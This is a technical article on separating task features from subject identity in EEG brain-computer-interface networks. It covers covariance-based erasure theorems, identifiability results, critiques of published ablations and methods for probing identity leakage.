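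Even true independence between the branches wouldn't establish the second conclusion. A task vector that encodes only electrode noise could be independent of the subject vector and contain no information about the hand, so the task loss has to keep the hand information in. Independence from the subject vector rules out leakage only if the subject vector identifies every person with certainty. If it doesn't reliably distinguish Ben from Carla, the task vector could contain the information that does.

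### What zero covariance does guarantee

Zero covariance proves more when one side of the comparison is the label itself. A one-hot label for a person's identity has one entry per person, with 1 for whoever supplied the trial and 0 for everyone else. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prove that linear classifiers can predict this label no better than a constant guess if and only if every feature has zero covariance with every entry of the label. The constant guess ignores the features and gives each person a probability equal to their share of the trials.

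The proof is short. The covariance between a feature and Anna's entry in the label is

(Anna's share of the trials) · (Anna's average − overall average)

so the covariances are all zero exactly when every person has the same average feature vector. Suppose they do. A linear classifier computes its scores as weighted sums of the features, so the average scores are also the same for everyone. The usual training losses are convex, which means that the average loss over a set of varying scores is never lower than the loss at their average. We can therefore replace every trial's scores with the common average without raising the loss, and this turns the classifier into a constant guess.

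Conversely, if a feature's covariance with Anna's label entry isn't zero, giving that feature a small weight in Anna's score can beat the best constant guess. As the weight moves away from zero, the cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classifiers) initially changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance, so a small weight with the same sign as the covariance lowers the loss.

"Better" here means a lower convex loss, not higher accuracy. Suppose a feature is −1 on three quarters of Anna's trials and 3 on the rest, while for Ben it is 1 on three quarters and −3 on the rest. Both averages are zero, so the theorem applies. Yet guessing Anna for negative values and Ben for positive ones is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression, trained to its optimum on these trials, would miss this pattern because it would give every trial the same score.

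The theorem also doesn't restrict nonlinear classifiers, which can exploit differences in spread or shape when the averages agree.

The paper's method, also called LEACE, edits the features of a trained network so that their covariances with the label become zero, while keeping the average squared change to the features as small as possible. In the earlier batch of four trials from Anna and Ben, it would turn Anna's task vector (0.8, 0.6) into (0.8, 0). The order of the subject features doesn't affect this result, because LEACE uses the identity labels and not the subject branch. Computing the edit requires these labels, but applying it to a new trial does not.

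EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, also describes a variant that uses the label of each trial it edits, and warns that this variant can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers. The simplest such edit subtracts each person's average. Suppose a feature takes only whole numbers, and its average is 1.3 for Anna and 1.6 for Ben. After the subtraction, Anna's values are −1.3, −0.3, 0.7 and so on, and Ben's are −1.6, −0.6, 0.4 and so on. Both averages are now zero, but a nonlinear classifier can use the decimals to tell them apart. The effect would be weaker with EEG features, which are rarely whole numbers.

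### From the label to the subject branch

PTSM compares the task vector with the subject vector, and not with the label. Its penalty has the same guarantee only under one condition. Suppose that on every trial the one-hot label z is an affine function of the subject vector s, meaning weighted sums plus constants:

z = As + b

Then Cov(t, z) = Cov(t, s)Aᵀ. If the covariance between the branches is zero, so is the covariance between the task vector and the label, and the LEACE theorem applies.

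If some entry of the label is not an affine function of the subject vector, the best linear prediction of that entry from the vector leaves a residual with positive variance. Like the errors of any linear regression, this residual has zero covariance with every subject feature. Its covariance with the label entry equals its own variance and is therefore positive. If the network puts the residual into the task vector, a linear classifier can use it to recognize the person while the penalty stays at zero. So the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

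Ben's leak is an example of this. His label entry is 1 for Ben and 0 for Anna and Carla. It has no linear trend in s, so the best linear prediction is 1/3 for everyone, and the residuals for Anna, Ben and Carla are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. Flipping the sign of these residuals and adding 5/3 gives the leaking task feature, 2, 1, 2.

Nothing in PTSM enforces the condition. Its subject classifier is a two-layer network with a nonlinear function (ReLU) between the layers, so it can recognize Anna, Ben and Carla from s alone. A linear classifier wouldn't enforce it either, because the scores −10s − 5, 0 and 10s − 5 pick the right person every time even though the label isn't an affine function of s. The labels of n people vary in n − 1 directions, so a subject vector with 64 entries can meet the condition for at most 65 people.

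A simple fix is to penalize the covariance between the task features and the identity labels directly. Another is to use the subject classifier's predicted probabilities in place of the subject vector, as in XCov. This gives the full LEACE guarantee when the predictions are certain and correct.

The guarantee covers only the trials used to compute the covariances and the people included in the subject label. A new user is not in that label, and their average feature vector may be far from the one the training subjects share. Cross-subject decoding is supposed to handle new users, but no theorem about the training labels can establish how close their averages will be to the shared one.

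### Labels that belong to the person

For a trait label such as a diagnosis, complete linear erasure of identity is self-defeating. Each person has one diagnosis, so we can compute the diagnosis label y from the identity label z by adding up the entries of everyone with that diagnosis. In symbols, y = Mz, where M is a table of ones and zeros. It follows that

Cov(t, y) = Cov(t, z)Mᵀ

If the task vector has zero covariance with identity, it also has zero covariance with the diagnosis. The LEACE theorem then implies that no linear classifier can predict the diagnosis from the task vector better than a constant guess.

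If all 63 people in Ugail and colleagues' depression study have the same average feature vector, then the 33 patients and the 30 controls also have the same average. A nonlinear classifier might still distinguish the two groups, but not if the task vector is fully independent of identity.

A more sensible goal is a task vector that reveals nothing about the person beyond the diagnosis. With equally many trials per person, identity among 63 people amounts to about 6 bits, and the diagnosis accounts for about 1 of them. One way is to equalize people's average vectors within each group while keeping the difference between patients and controls. But the averages of 33 patients can differ in 32 directions, and those of 30 controls in 29. Erasing all 61 directions would leave little of a vector with 64 entries, and might erase the diagnosis as well if the vector were shorter.

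### Unequal numbers of trials

A weaker form of the same conflict can affect paired labels. Everyone in a motor imagery study may imagine moving each hand equally often, but after the researchers discard noisy trials, Anna might have more left-hand trials than Ben. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this situation for a task and a personal attribute that each take two values.

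Suppose that 75% of Anna's remaining trials and 25% of Ben's are left-hand trials. Let h be a perfect hand feature, 1 for left and −1 for right. Its average is 0.5 for Anna and −0.5 for Ben, so it covaries with identity, although it says nothing about the person beyond which hand they imagined. If the network also has an identity feature a, 1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, it can cancel the covariance by using h − a/2 in place of h:

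| | Left hand | Right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Ben | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Both averages are now zero, but among left-hand trials the feature separates Anna from Ben perfectly, which h did not. The hand is also harder to read, because Anna's left-hand trials and Ben's right-hand trials, the most common kinds in this dataset, are now 1 apart instead of 2. In general the distance is 2(1 − β), where β is Anna's share of left-hand trials minus Ben's. When β is 1, all of Anna's trials are left-hand and all of Ben's are right-hand, so the hand is a trait label and the distance is zero.

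He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable if β isn't zero. Features whose averages differ between the two hands then can't have equal averages for the two people both overall and within each hand. Their alternative to LEACE equalizes the two people's averages only within each task label, which would leave h unchanged.

They tried both edits on chest X-rays, aiming to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the image showed a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. With the alternative, linear classifiers regained most of the diagnostic performance they had lost to LEACE, and the leakage of tube information among images with the same diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

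Balanced trials remove this conflict, but features can still reveal the person to someone who knows the task. He et al. give an example based on the exclusive-or function. An EEG version would be a feature that equals 1 for Anna's left hand and Ben's right hand, and −1 otherwise. With balanced trials, this feature is independent of the person and of the hand when each is considered separately. But anyone who knows the hand, perhaps from another feature in the same vector, can use this feature to identify the person.

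### Rotated features

Even if the task vector contains no information about the person, its 64 entries may still be impossible to label, because removing correlations inside a branch doesn't determine which direction each feature represents.

Let h be the hand again, and let e be 1 for a strong imagined grip and −1 for a weak one, with all four combinations equally common. Rotating the pair (h, e) by 45 degrees gives two new features:

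(h + e)/√2 and (h − e)/√2

Both pairs have variances of one and a covariance of zero, as would a pair rotated by any other angle. The first rotated feature is 1.41 for a strong left grip, −1.41 for a weak right grip and 0 for the other two combinations, so neither "hand" nor "grip" alone describes it.

The classifier doesn't determine the rotation of the features, because it can adjust to any rotation. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove that the best-fitting linear predictors give identical predictions after any invertible linear transformation of the features.

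PTSM does not penalize covariance within a branch. Its covariance ratio even mildly favors duplicate features, because the norm in the denominator is 1.41 for two uncorrelated features with a variance of one and 2 for two identical ones.

A sparsity penalty can determine the axes because the L1 norm changes under rotation. Suppose two independent features each equal 1 on 10% of trials and 0 on the rest. Their L1 norm averages 0.20, and a 45-degree rotation raises the average to 0.27. Training with an L1 penalty would therefore favor the original features over this rotation.

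However, the L1 penalty favors the original features over the rotated ones only if the original features are absent often enough. If each equals 1 on 90% of trials, the L1 norm averages 1.80 for the original pair and 1.40 for the rotated pair. The rotated pair has the lower penalty whenever the original features are active on more than about 59% of trials. With h and e, which are never zero, the L1 norm is 2 on every trial before the rotation and 1.41 after it, so the penalty favors the rotated features, which have no clear meaning.

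The imagined hand is a factor of this kind, since every trial has one. A network could avoid the problem by using separate "left" and "right" features that are each 0 or 1. Rotating those features raises the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41, so a sparsity penalty discourages mixing them. But their covariance is −0.25, because one is on whenever the other is off, so a penalty like DeCov would discourage using them.

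### Independence and the impossibility theorem

Requiring independence constrains the axes more than requiring zero covariance does. The rotated features above are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the features, which makes them uncorrelated with equal variances, and then looks for the rotation that makes them as independent as possible. If the features are a linear mixture of independent factors and none is normally distributed, ICA recovers the factors up to their order, sign and scale. It cannot separate normal factors from each other because, once whitened, they stay independent under every rotation.

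However, a recording need not be a linear mixture of its factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that recovering the factors from unlabeled data is impossible if the mixing can be an arbitrary function. The theorem is that if two or more independent factors have a joint probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations make each new factor depend on every old one while leaving the joint distribution unchanged.

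Such a transformation is easy to build for two factors:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, and then with the value at that percentile of a normal distribution. The factors are now independent and normal.
2. Rotate the pair by 30 degrees. The results are still independent and normal, but each is a mixture of the two originals.
3. Convert each result back to the original distribution by reversing step 1.

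The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones. Any process that generates recordings from the old factors has a counterpart that starts from the new factors, undoes the three steps and then proceeds as before. Both processes produce identical recordings. The recordings alone can't determine which pair of factors is the real one, so any features a method learns from them alone will be entangled with respect to at least one pair.

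Locatello and colleagues argue that a method needs assumptions about both the network and the data, not that the problem is hopeless in practice. Their theorem doesn't cover methods that use labels, or discrete factors such as left or right, which have no density. PTSM has labels for the hand and the person, so the theorem doesn't rule out separating those two. But no label distinguishes one entry of the task vector from another, so the ambiguity remains within that vector unless something else removes it.

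Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, remove it by restricting how the data can arise. They assume that the factors are independent and non-normal, and that the process generating the data from them is smooth, invertible and nearly preserves distances, so equal steps in the factors cause roughly equal changes in the data. This excludes the kind of strong warping used in the three steps. If an autoencoder then reconstructs the data perfectly with a decoder that also nearly preserves distances, whitening and ICA recover the factors approximately, up to order and sign. The approximation gets worse as the distortion grows.

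Raw EEG power wouldn't fit the distance assumption well. In the earlier example, imagining a left-hand movement lowered Anna's mu power by 3 units and Ben's by 1.2. The two changes are equal on a logarithmic scale, so using log power as the input could bring the data closer to the assumption. The experimenter can partly control independence, because a balanced design makes the hand independent of the person. But it doesn't make skull thickness, age and alpha power independent of one another. PTSM also has no decoder, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as stated.

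Nelson and colleagues also tested the effect of the axes on microscope images of cells. They trained classifiers on features from a large pretrained network to tell genetically altered cells from controls, then tested them on plates of cells left out of training, much as an EEG researcher tests on new people. The score was the probability that the classifier ranks an altered sample above a control, so guessing gives 0.5. For the gene *MTOR*, whitened features scored 0.690, whitened features with an ICA rotation 0.705, and whitened features with a random rotation 0.679. The ICA rotation scored highest for all six genes, with gains over whitening alone of 0.004 to 0.025.

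Covariances can't explain these differences, because all three sets of features are uncorrelated with equal variances. The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one feature at a time, so they benefit when useful information lies along single axes. The differences are evidence that the ICA axes are better for this kind of classifier, but not that each axis represents a single biological factor.

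### Learning from many tasks

Lachapelle and colleagues instead use labels and don't require independent factors. In their setup, many tasks share one feature vector, and each task has its own linear predictor that may use only a few of the features. Their theorem therefore applies sparsity to the predictors' weights, whereas PTSM applies it to the activations.

To see why this fixes the axes, suppose one task depends only on the hand and another only on the grip. Each predictor needs one nonzero weight with the features h and e, but two with the rotated features. If we allow only as many weights as the true factors require, the rotated features can't fit the data. This argument doesn't depend on how often a factor is active, so it avoids L1's problem with factors that are always present.

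The theorem guarantees the true factors up to order and scale under these assumptions:

- There are infinitely many tasks, and in each one the label depends on the data only through weighted sums of the true factors.
- The distribution of the labels determines the values of those sums, as it does in regression with normal noise of a fixed size.
- The factors vary in every direction, and so do the weights across tasks.
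- Among tasks that use the same factors, the weights don't repeat or fall into a smaller subspace with positive probability.
- For every factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others.
- The encoder is continuous, the predictors fit the labels perfectly, and none uses more features than the true number of factors for its task.

The fifth assumption specifies which tasks are needed. With three factors, three tasks that each use a different pair would satisfy it. The assumption fails if the first two factors always appear together, and Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that factors grouped this way would stay mixed.

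A motor imagery dataset with labels for the hand and the person has only two tasks, which is far too few. Treating each pair of people as a task would give 1,953 tasks for 63 people, but probably not many of them would depend on only a few factors, because two people usually differ in skull, electrode placement and background rhythms all at once. A dataset with many separate annotations for each recording would come closer to what is needed.

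### What the number of labels allows

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask what an ordinary classifier with a single set of labels can recover. They assume that an invertible function turns the factors into the data, and that a softmax converts weighted sums of the factors into label probabilities. They also assume that the network has a continuous encoder and a linear classifier, and that training finds the best possible fit.

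The central quantity is the number of independent directions in which the factors affect the label probabilities. If the network has at least that many features, the part of the feature vector the classifier uses is a linear function of the true factors. If it has fewer, the best features are generally a nonlinear distortion. The part the classifier ignores can be anything.

With two labels, only the difference between their scores matters, and that is one weighted sum of the factors. A left-or-right label therefore determines one direction, and the other 63 directions of a 64-entry vector are free. (PTSM's task classifier has a hidden layer, so the theorem would apply to that layer at best and not to the task vector.)

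Zhou and Klindt then give two ways to get from a linear mixture to individual factors. One assumes that the label comes first and produces the factors, which suits motor imagery, where people are cued which hand to imagine moving. Under this assumption, each feature encodes one factor if several conditions hold. The factors must be nonnegative, independent within each label and exponentially distributed. The labels must be equally common, and the product of the factors' exponential rates must be the same for every label. There must be more labels than factors and exactly as many features as factors. The features must be nonnegative with a fixed variance within each label, and among the networks that fit best, training must choose the one with the smallest average squared activation.

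The last requirement rules out mixtures. If two independent factors are exponential, each with a mean and variance of one, a feature equal to one of them has an average square of 2. An equal mixture, with both weights at 0.71, has the same variance but a higher mean, so its average square is 3. A difference of the two factors would have a lower mean, but it would sometimes be negative, which violates the assumptions. PTSM doesn't meet this condition because ELU allows negative values.

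The researchers say that their assumptions rarely hold exactly in real data. In their tests, the result held under moderate departures from the exponential distribution, the independence within labels and the condition on the rates, but it degraded substantially when factors could be negative.

The other way leaves the features mixed and separates them afterwards. It assumes that the factors produce the label and that at most k of them are nonzero at a time. Suppose three factors contribute to two features in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The feature vector (2, 2) could come from the third factor alone or from the first two together. If only one factor can be nonzero at a time, it must come from the third. In general, recovery works if no combination of up to 2k factors cancels out in the features. Zhou and Klindt offer this as an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders,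 although an autoencoder also has to estimate the directions. They consider the largest gap to be whether real data come from a true set of sparse factors.

The number of labels limits both ways. The first needs more labels than factors, so two labels allow only one factor. For the second, if there are more factors than directions in which they affect the labels, any 2k factors must contribute in independent directions, where k is the number of factors active at a time. This takes at least 2k directions and therefore at least 2k + 1 labels. Even one active factor at a time would need a third class besides left and right, such as imagined foot movement, and two would need five classes.

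## Ablations that remove one penalty at a time

PTSM's penalties may be useful even though the theorem behind them is false. Researchers usually test this with an ablation, in which they remove one component, retrain the network and measure how much worse it performs. For EEG decoders, performance usually means accuracy on people who supplied no training data.

### What accuracy on new people can show

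High accuracy on new people shows that a network has learned task information that carries over between people. If removing a penalty lowers that accuracy, the penalty was helping, at least in that network and on that dataset.

A drop in accuracy after removing a penalty doesn't show that the penalty helped by separating task from subject information. The classifier can ignore a task feature that identifies the person, so a network whose task features leak subject information can be as accurate as one whose features don't. Accuracy doesn't measure interpretability either, because the classifier can adjust to rotated features even when no one can say what each feature represents.

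Li and colleagues describe pretraining methods that give recordings from the same person similar features and recordings from different people dissimilar ones. This seems to help on later tasks, perhaps because a classifier can ignore identity more easily when the features encode it clearly. So a network can become more accurate on new people even as its features reveal more about who they are.

### PTSM with one penalty missing

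Jing and colleagues ran their ablations on OpenBMI, a public dataset in which 54 people imagined moving the left or right hand in two sessions. They trained on some people and tested on others, but don't say how many were in each group. They report accuracy before and after adaptation to the new person. The adaptation procedure they describe uses a little of that person's data to retrain the part of the network that produces the personalized mask, and freezes the rest.

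In session 1, before adaptation, PTSM had an accuracy of 71.87%. The seven other methods tested ranged from 62.57% for EEGNet, a small standard network, to 68.56% for SBLEST, a sparse Bayesian method. The table shows PTSM's accuracy with the penalties removed one at a time, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Network | Session 1, before | Session 1, after | Session 2, before | Session 2, after |
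|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PTSM | 71.87 | 72.53 | 72.67 | 73.26 |
| No orthogonality | 68.27 (−3.60) | 69.33 (−3.20) | 69.45 (−3.22) | 70.91 (−2.35) |
| No covariance term | 67.84 (−4.03) | 68.92 (−3.61) | 68.43 (−4.24) | 69.59 (−3.67) |
| No variance term | 68.03 (−3.84) | 69.26 (−3.27) | 68.75 (−3.92) | 69.43 (−3.83) |
| No sparsity | 69.35 (−2.52) | 70.57 (−1.96) | 69.96 (−2.71) | 70.28 (−2.98) |

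Removing the covariance penalty causes the largest drop in three columns and the second largest in the other. This supports Jing and colleagues' conclusion that covariance is one of the two terms that matter most, but the results don't support their conclusion that orthogonality is the other. Removing the variance term causes a larger drop than removing orthogonality in all four columns, and so does removing sparsity in the last column.

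Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The article gives each figure an uncertainty of about 0.4 to 0.6 points but doesn't define it. This is too small to be the spread across people, since *A Domain Generalization Method for EEG* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a standard deviation of 9.5 points across people for EEGNet on the same dataset. The PTSM uncertainties probably describe variation across repeated training runs. If so, the drops of 2 to 4 points are unlikely to come from random variation in training, but they could still change with a different group of people.

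The variance term rewards leaks as well as useful features, so its effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalties work by separating the branches. It also offsets the L1 penalty, so removing either one can reduce accuracy simply because the weights on the remaining terms are no longer balanced. Jing and colleagues don't say whether they searched for good weights again after removing a term. If they didn't, the comparison unfairly favored the full network.

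The drops also can't be added up to give the penalties' combined effect. In session 1 before adaptation they total 13.99 points, so if each penalty contributed separately, a network with none of them would score 57.88%, well below EEGNet. That seems unlikely, but Jing and colleagues did not train a network with all four penalties removed, so we don't know whether together they add 4 points, 14 points or something in between. PTSM's lead over SBLEST in the same column disappears when any one of the orthogonality, covariance or variance penalties is removed.

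They also removed both masks while keeping the penalties, and session 1 accuracy before adaptation fell to 67.54%. Removing only the personalized mask gave 68.19%, and removing only the common mask gave 69.33%. The personalized mask was more useful than the common mask in every column, even for people the network had never seen. It can help with new people because the network computes it from each recording, so it can adjust to a new person's electrodes or rhythms. Information about the person can evidently help with the task, as it would if it were used to move the threshold that mislabeled Ben's recordings.

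The results after adaptation are harder to interpret. A network without masks has nothing to adapt under the article's procedure, yet its accuracy in session 2 rose by 0.67 points after adaptation, slightly more than the full network's 0.59.

PTSM also beat the best competing method on three other tasks, by 2.5 points on another motor imagery dataset, 3.4 on brain responses to stimuli and 4.5 on detecting which speaker a person was listening to. Jing and colleagues ran no ablations on these tasks, so the evidence for the individual penalties comes from one dataset.

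None of their experiments tested for leakage. They didn't try to identify people from the task vector, with or without the penalties, and they didn't report how well the subject classifier worked. They also acknowledge that they have not rigorously evaluated whether the masks make neuroscientific sense.

As a basic check of this kind, Jin and colleagues mapped the weights their network gave to each electrode for five people from each of three datasets. The weights were highest over the left motor area for imagined right-hand movement and over the right motor area for imagined left-hand movement, as physiology predicts. This supports the electrode weighting, but the network applies those weights before it splits its features, so the maps don't show whether the split worked.

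### A penalty that needs a partner

*iMIND* (Yin, Li and Ding, 2025) includes the kind of combined ablation that PTSM lacks. Its network uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Eight people looked at photographs in a scanner, and the network had to predict which objects were in each photograph and which person the scan came from.

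An encoder converts each scan into 280 vectors of 768 numbers. The network then multiplies every vector by a learned 768-by-768 matrix B. Of the resulting coordinates, 700 form the object part and 68 form the subject part. An orthonormality loss keeps the directions perpendicular and of length 1:

orthonormality loss = ‖BBᵀ − I‖²

Here, I is the identity matrix. Unlike PTSM's branches, the two parts share one set of coordinates. Perpendicular parts can still contain the same information, so orthonormality does not guarantee perfect separation, although Yin and colleagues say it does. The encoder and the other losses determine whether the subject's identity ends up only in the subject part.

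They measured object recognition by mean average precision, which is 100% when, for every object, all images containing it rank above all others. The table gives the scores with and without the orthonormality loss and the subject loss, which trains the subject part to identify the person.

| | No subject loss | Subject loss |
|---|---|---|
| No orthonormality loss | 67.29 | 71.21 |
| Orthonormality loss | 67.19 | 78.36 |

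Orthonormality made almost no difference by itself, but it added 7.15 points when the subject loss was present. This makes sense because, without a subject loss, the network isn't trained to put any particular information in the 68 subject coordinates. Single ablations can be misleading, because their drops may not add up. Removing only orthonormality causes a drop of 7.15 points and removing only the subject loss causes a drop of 11.17, but removing both causes a drop of 11.07 rather than the sum, 18.32. PTSM's separate drops may overlap in the same way.

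Raising the weight of the orthonormality loss from 0.1 to 1 lowered the score by 2.95 points, but raising the weight to 10 lowered the score by only 0.84. The lack of a pattern suggests that differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance, though the 7.15-point gain is well above that.

A bigger problem is that the network also received features of the photograph itself, from an image model called CLIP. It scored only 31.0% from brain activity alone, so most of the 78.36% comes from access to the picture. The ablation doesn't measure how much orthonormality helps to decode brain activity.

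The ablation also used new photographs but the same eight people. In a separate test, Yin and colleagues trained on seven people and scored 78.42% on the eighth, compared with 79.09% when the eighth person was in the training data. The network had the photographs in this test too, so the small gap is less encouraging than it sounds.

The subject part identified the right person 99.9% of the time, compared with 28.3% for a linear classifier applied to the scans. This shows that the subject part contains identity information, but the object part may contain it too. The high accuracy may also be partly due to how the researchers prepared the data. People had between 12,682 and 17,907 measurement points, and the researchers extended each list to 17,920 by repeating values from its beginning, so a network might recognize a person by the amount of repetition.

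### Small effects and large choices

Jin and colleagues' network splits its features into task-related and task-unrelated parts of equal size. It has no identity classifier. Its separation loss is minus the straight-line distance between the two parts, so training pushes them apart. Distance is an even weaker measure of separation than orthogonality, because if one part is always the negative of the other, they can be far apart and still contain the same information.

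The researchers tested the network on one person at a time after training it on everyone else in the same dataset. The first two datasets involve imagined left- and right-hand movements, and the third also includes imagined foot and tongue movements.

| Network | 52 people | 54 people (OpenBMI) | 9 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 77.36 | 84.08 | 64.74 |
| No separation loss | 76.58 | 83.38 | 63.52 |
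| No alignment loss | 75.56 | 81.90 | 62.98 |
| No loss tying the task part to the encoder's output | 75.71 | 82.46 | 62.04 |
| Ordinary classifier | 73.32 | 82.61 | 59.93 |

Removing the separation loss changed accuracy the least on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. A difference this small could be real if it were consistent from person to person, but the article reports only the spread of the accuracies (about 9 to 11 points), not the spread of the differences.

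The classifier compares the task features with a typical example of each class, and an ordinary tuning setting called the temperature controls how sharply it distinguishes between the classes. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased accuracy on the 52-person dataset from 72.68% to 77.36%, six times the effect of the separation loss. The main results use the best temperature for each dataset, which was 5 for the first two and 1 for the third. The article doesn't mention using a separate group of people to choose the temperature, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

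The differences between research groups are even larger. Jin and colleagues got 78.28% from EEGNet on OpenBMI, about 15 points more than EEGNet scored in the PTSM study and 5 points more than PTSM's best result. On the nine-person dataset, they got 61.67% from EEGNet, while *Subject Separation Network for Reducing Calibration Time of MI-Based BCI* reports 26.62%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

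Li and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the lack of a standard procedure. Researchers filter the signals, exclude trials and participants, and split the data differently. These choices can change accuracy by as much as the improvements reported for new methods. Testing every method with the same procedure in one study helps, but the procedure may still favor the researchers' own network.

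### Adversarial training and alignment

Few studies use penalties to separate task features from subject features. In *Cross-variability decoding for motor imagery EEG signals*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 studies and classed three as disentanglement, nine as mainly adversarial learning and 25 as mainly statistical alignment.

Adversarial training adds a classifier trained to identify the person from the task features. The encoder receives the reverse of the classifier's gradient, so it learns to make identification harder. This targets identity directly, and a nonlinear classifier can detect nonlinear relationships that a covariance penalty misses. However, the encoder only has to prevent that particular classifier from identifying the person.

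Alignment makes the features of different people statistically similar. Some methods match people's average features, often after a nonlinear transformation. Others, including Jin and colleagues' method, match their covariance matrices. Matching only covariances can miss an obvious leak of subject information. In the earlier counterexample, the task feature that identified Ben never varies within a person, so the covariance matrices for Anna, Ben and Carla are all zero and already match.

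The Subject Separation Network uses the shared encoder, private encoders, decoder and orthogonality penalty of Bousmalis and colleagues' design, with an adversarial loss that trains the shared encoder to produce similar features for two people. For each new user, the researchers trained eight of these networks, one for each other person in the nine-person dataset, and combined the networks' predictions by vote. Training included unlabeled trials from the new user, so this is an easier test than decoding someone whose data the network has never seen.

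The full Subject Separation Network was right 57.65% of the time, compared with 54.97% for CDAN, an adversarial method without private encoders. All the individual accuracies are multiples of 1/58, which implies 58 test trials per person. If so, the Subject Separation Network got 301 of 522 trials right, 14 more than CDAN. It did better on five people, worse on three and the same on one, so its advantage could easily be due to chance.

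The researchers never removed the orthogonality penalty, and the system also had a decoder and eight voting networks, so even a clear advantage wouldn't have shown that orthogonality was responsible. They did try a different encoder, which scored 26.49%, and a different reconstruction loss, with which training failed. They also replaced the adversarial loss with an alignment loss, but training didn't converge properly, possibly because of tuning.

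PTSM's comparison with adversarial training also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. DANN, a standard adversarial method, scored 65.46% in session 1 before adaptation, 6.4 points less than PTSM. Without its masks, PTSM leads DANN by only 2.1 points and falls slightly behind TSMNet, an alignment method that scored 67.83%. The three networks also have different encoders, which could account for some of the remaining differences.

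The ablation by Jin and colleagues comes closest to a fair test because it compares the alignment and separation losses in the same network. Removing alignment lowered performance by 1.80, 2.18 and 1.76 points on the three datasets, while removing separation lowered it by 0.78, 0.70 and 1.22. Alignment was therefore more useful in that network, but the separation loss was a distance loss, so the ablation doesn't show how alignment compares with orthogonality or covariance penalties between branches.

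None of these studies compared an orthogonality penalty, an adversarial loss and an alignment loss one at a time in the same encoder, with equal effort spent tuning each. Of the 80 studies from the wider literature that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 66 didn't make clear whether the researchers had chosen their settings on independent validation data, and 31 didn't report whether the researchers had reasonably optimized the competing methods.

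Shared competitions can remove some of this uncertainty. Li and colleagues describe the 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge, whose organizers provide recordings from more than 3,000 people and run the submitted models themselves. But the entries are complete systems that differ in many ways, so we can't tell from their ranking what a single penalty contributed.

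## Probes that test what each part still encodes

A probe can test whether a task vector still identifies the person, which accuracy on new people doesn't measure. Jing and colleagues ran no probes on PTSM, but researchers who probed other EEG networks found plenty of identity information, even in a branch meant for the task.

### Running a leakage test

Suppose we have a trained network with two branches and want to know what its task vectors reveal about the person. A sound test has these steps:

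1. Freeze the network, so that it can't adapt to the test, and compute the task and subject vectors for every trial.
2. Split each person's trials by time. Train the probes on the earlier trials and test them on the later ones, preferably from another day.
3. Train new probes, both linear and nonlinear, to identify the person from the task vector.
4. Compare their accuracy with chance and with the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled identity labels.
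5. Repeat the test separately for left-hand and right-hand trials.
6. Train other probes to read the hand from the subject vector, and test them on people who weren't in their training data.

The split by time matters because neighboring moments in a recording resemble each other. With a random split, a probe could match a test moment to a training moment one second earlier without picking up anything lasting about the person. Even with a split by time, the electrodes stay in the same places throughout a session, so testing on another session is the only way to tell whether the probe is detecting the person or the position of the cap.

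The identity probe needs test trials from people it was trained on, because it can only output identities from its training data. For new people, *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) instead tests how well a network's features predict a recording's power spectrum. The real features of three EEG networks predicted it better than random or shuffled features did. But the spectrum includes the mu rhythm, which responds to the task, so the result mixes leakage about the person with information that a task vector should contain.

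Chance accuracy for a probe that predicts identity depends on the number of people. With 36 people it is 2.8%, so a probe that is right 20% of the time has found a lot of identity information.

One kind of nonlinear probe can miss information that another kind finds. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an edit to remove an attribute from text features. After the edit, on one dataset, a four-layer network predicted the attribute with 52.9% accuracy, while a nearest-neighbor classifier, which uses the labels of similar examples, reached 57.3%. Always giving the most common answer would be right 50.1% of the time.

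Testing each hand separately catches features like the exclusive-or example, which identify the person only when the hand is known. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) applies this test to several erasure methods. On a dataset of short biographies, most of the methods still leaked heavily within each class, even though they met a limit on ordinary linear leakage.

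A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) erases the relevant directions inside a running network and measures how much performance drops. As controls, it also erases random directions or directions computed from shuffled data.

### An early warning from text

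Adversarial training already includes a classifier that tries to identify the person, but that classifier's failure does not show that the identifying information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of Twitter messages while an adversarial classifier tried to predict the author's race, which was itself estimated from location and wording. After 50 passes through the data, the adversarial classifier was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

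Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. During training, the encoder only has to defeat the adversarial classifier's current weights, which keep changing along with the encoder. Once the encoder is frozen, a new classifier has time to learn to use the information that remains.

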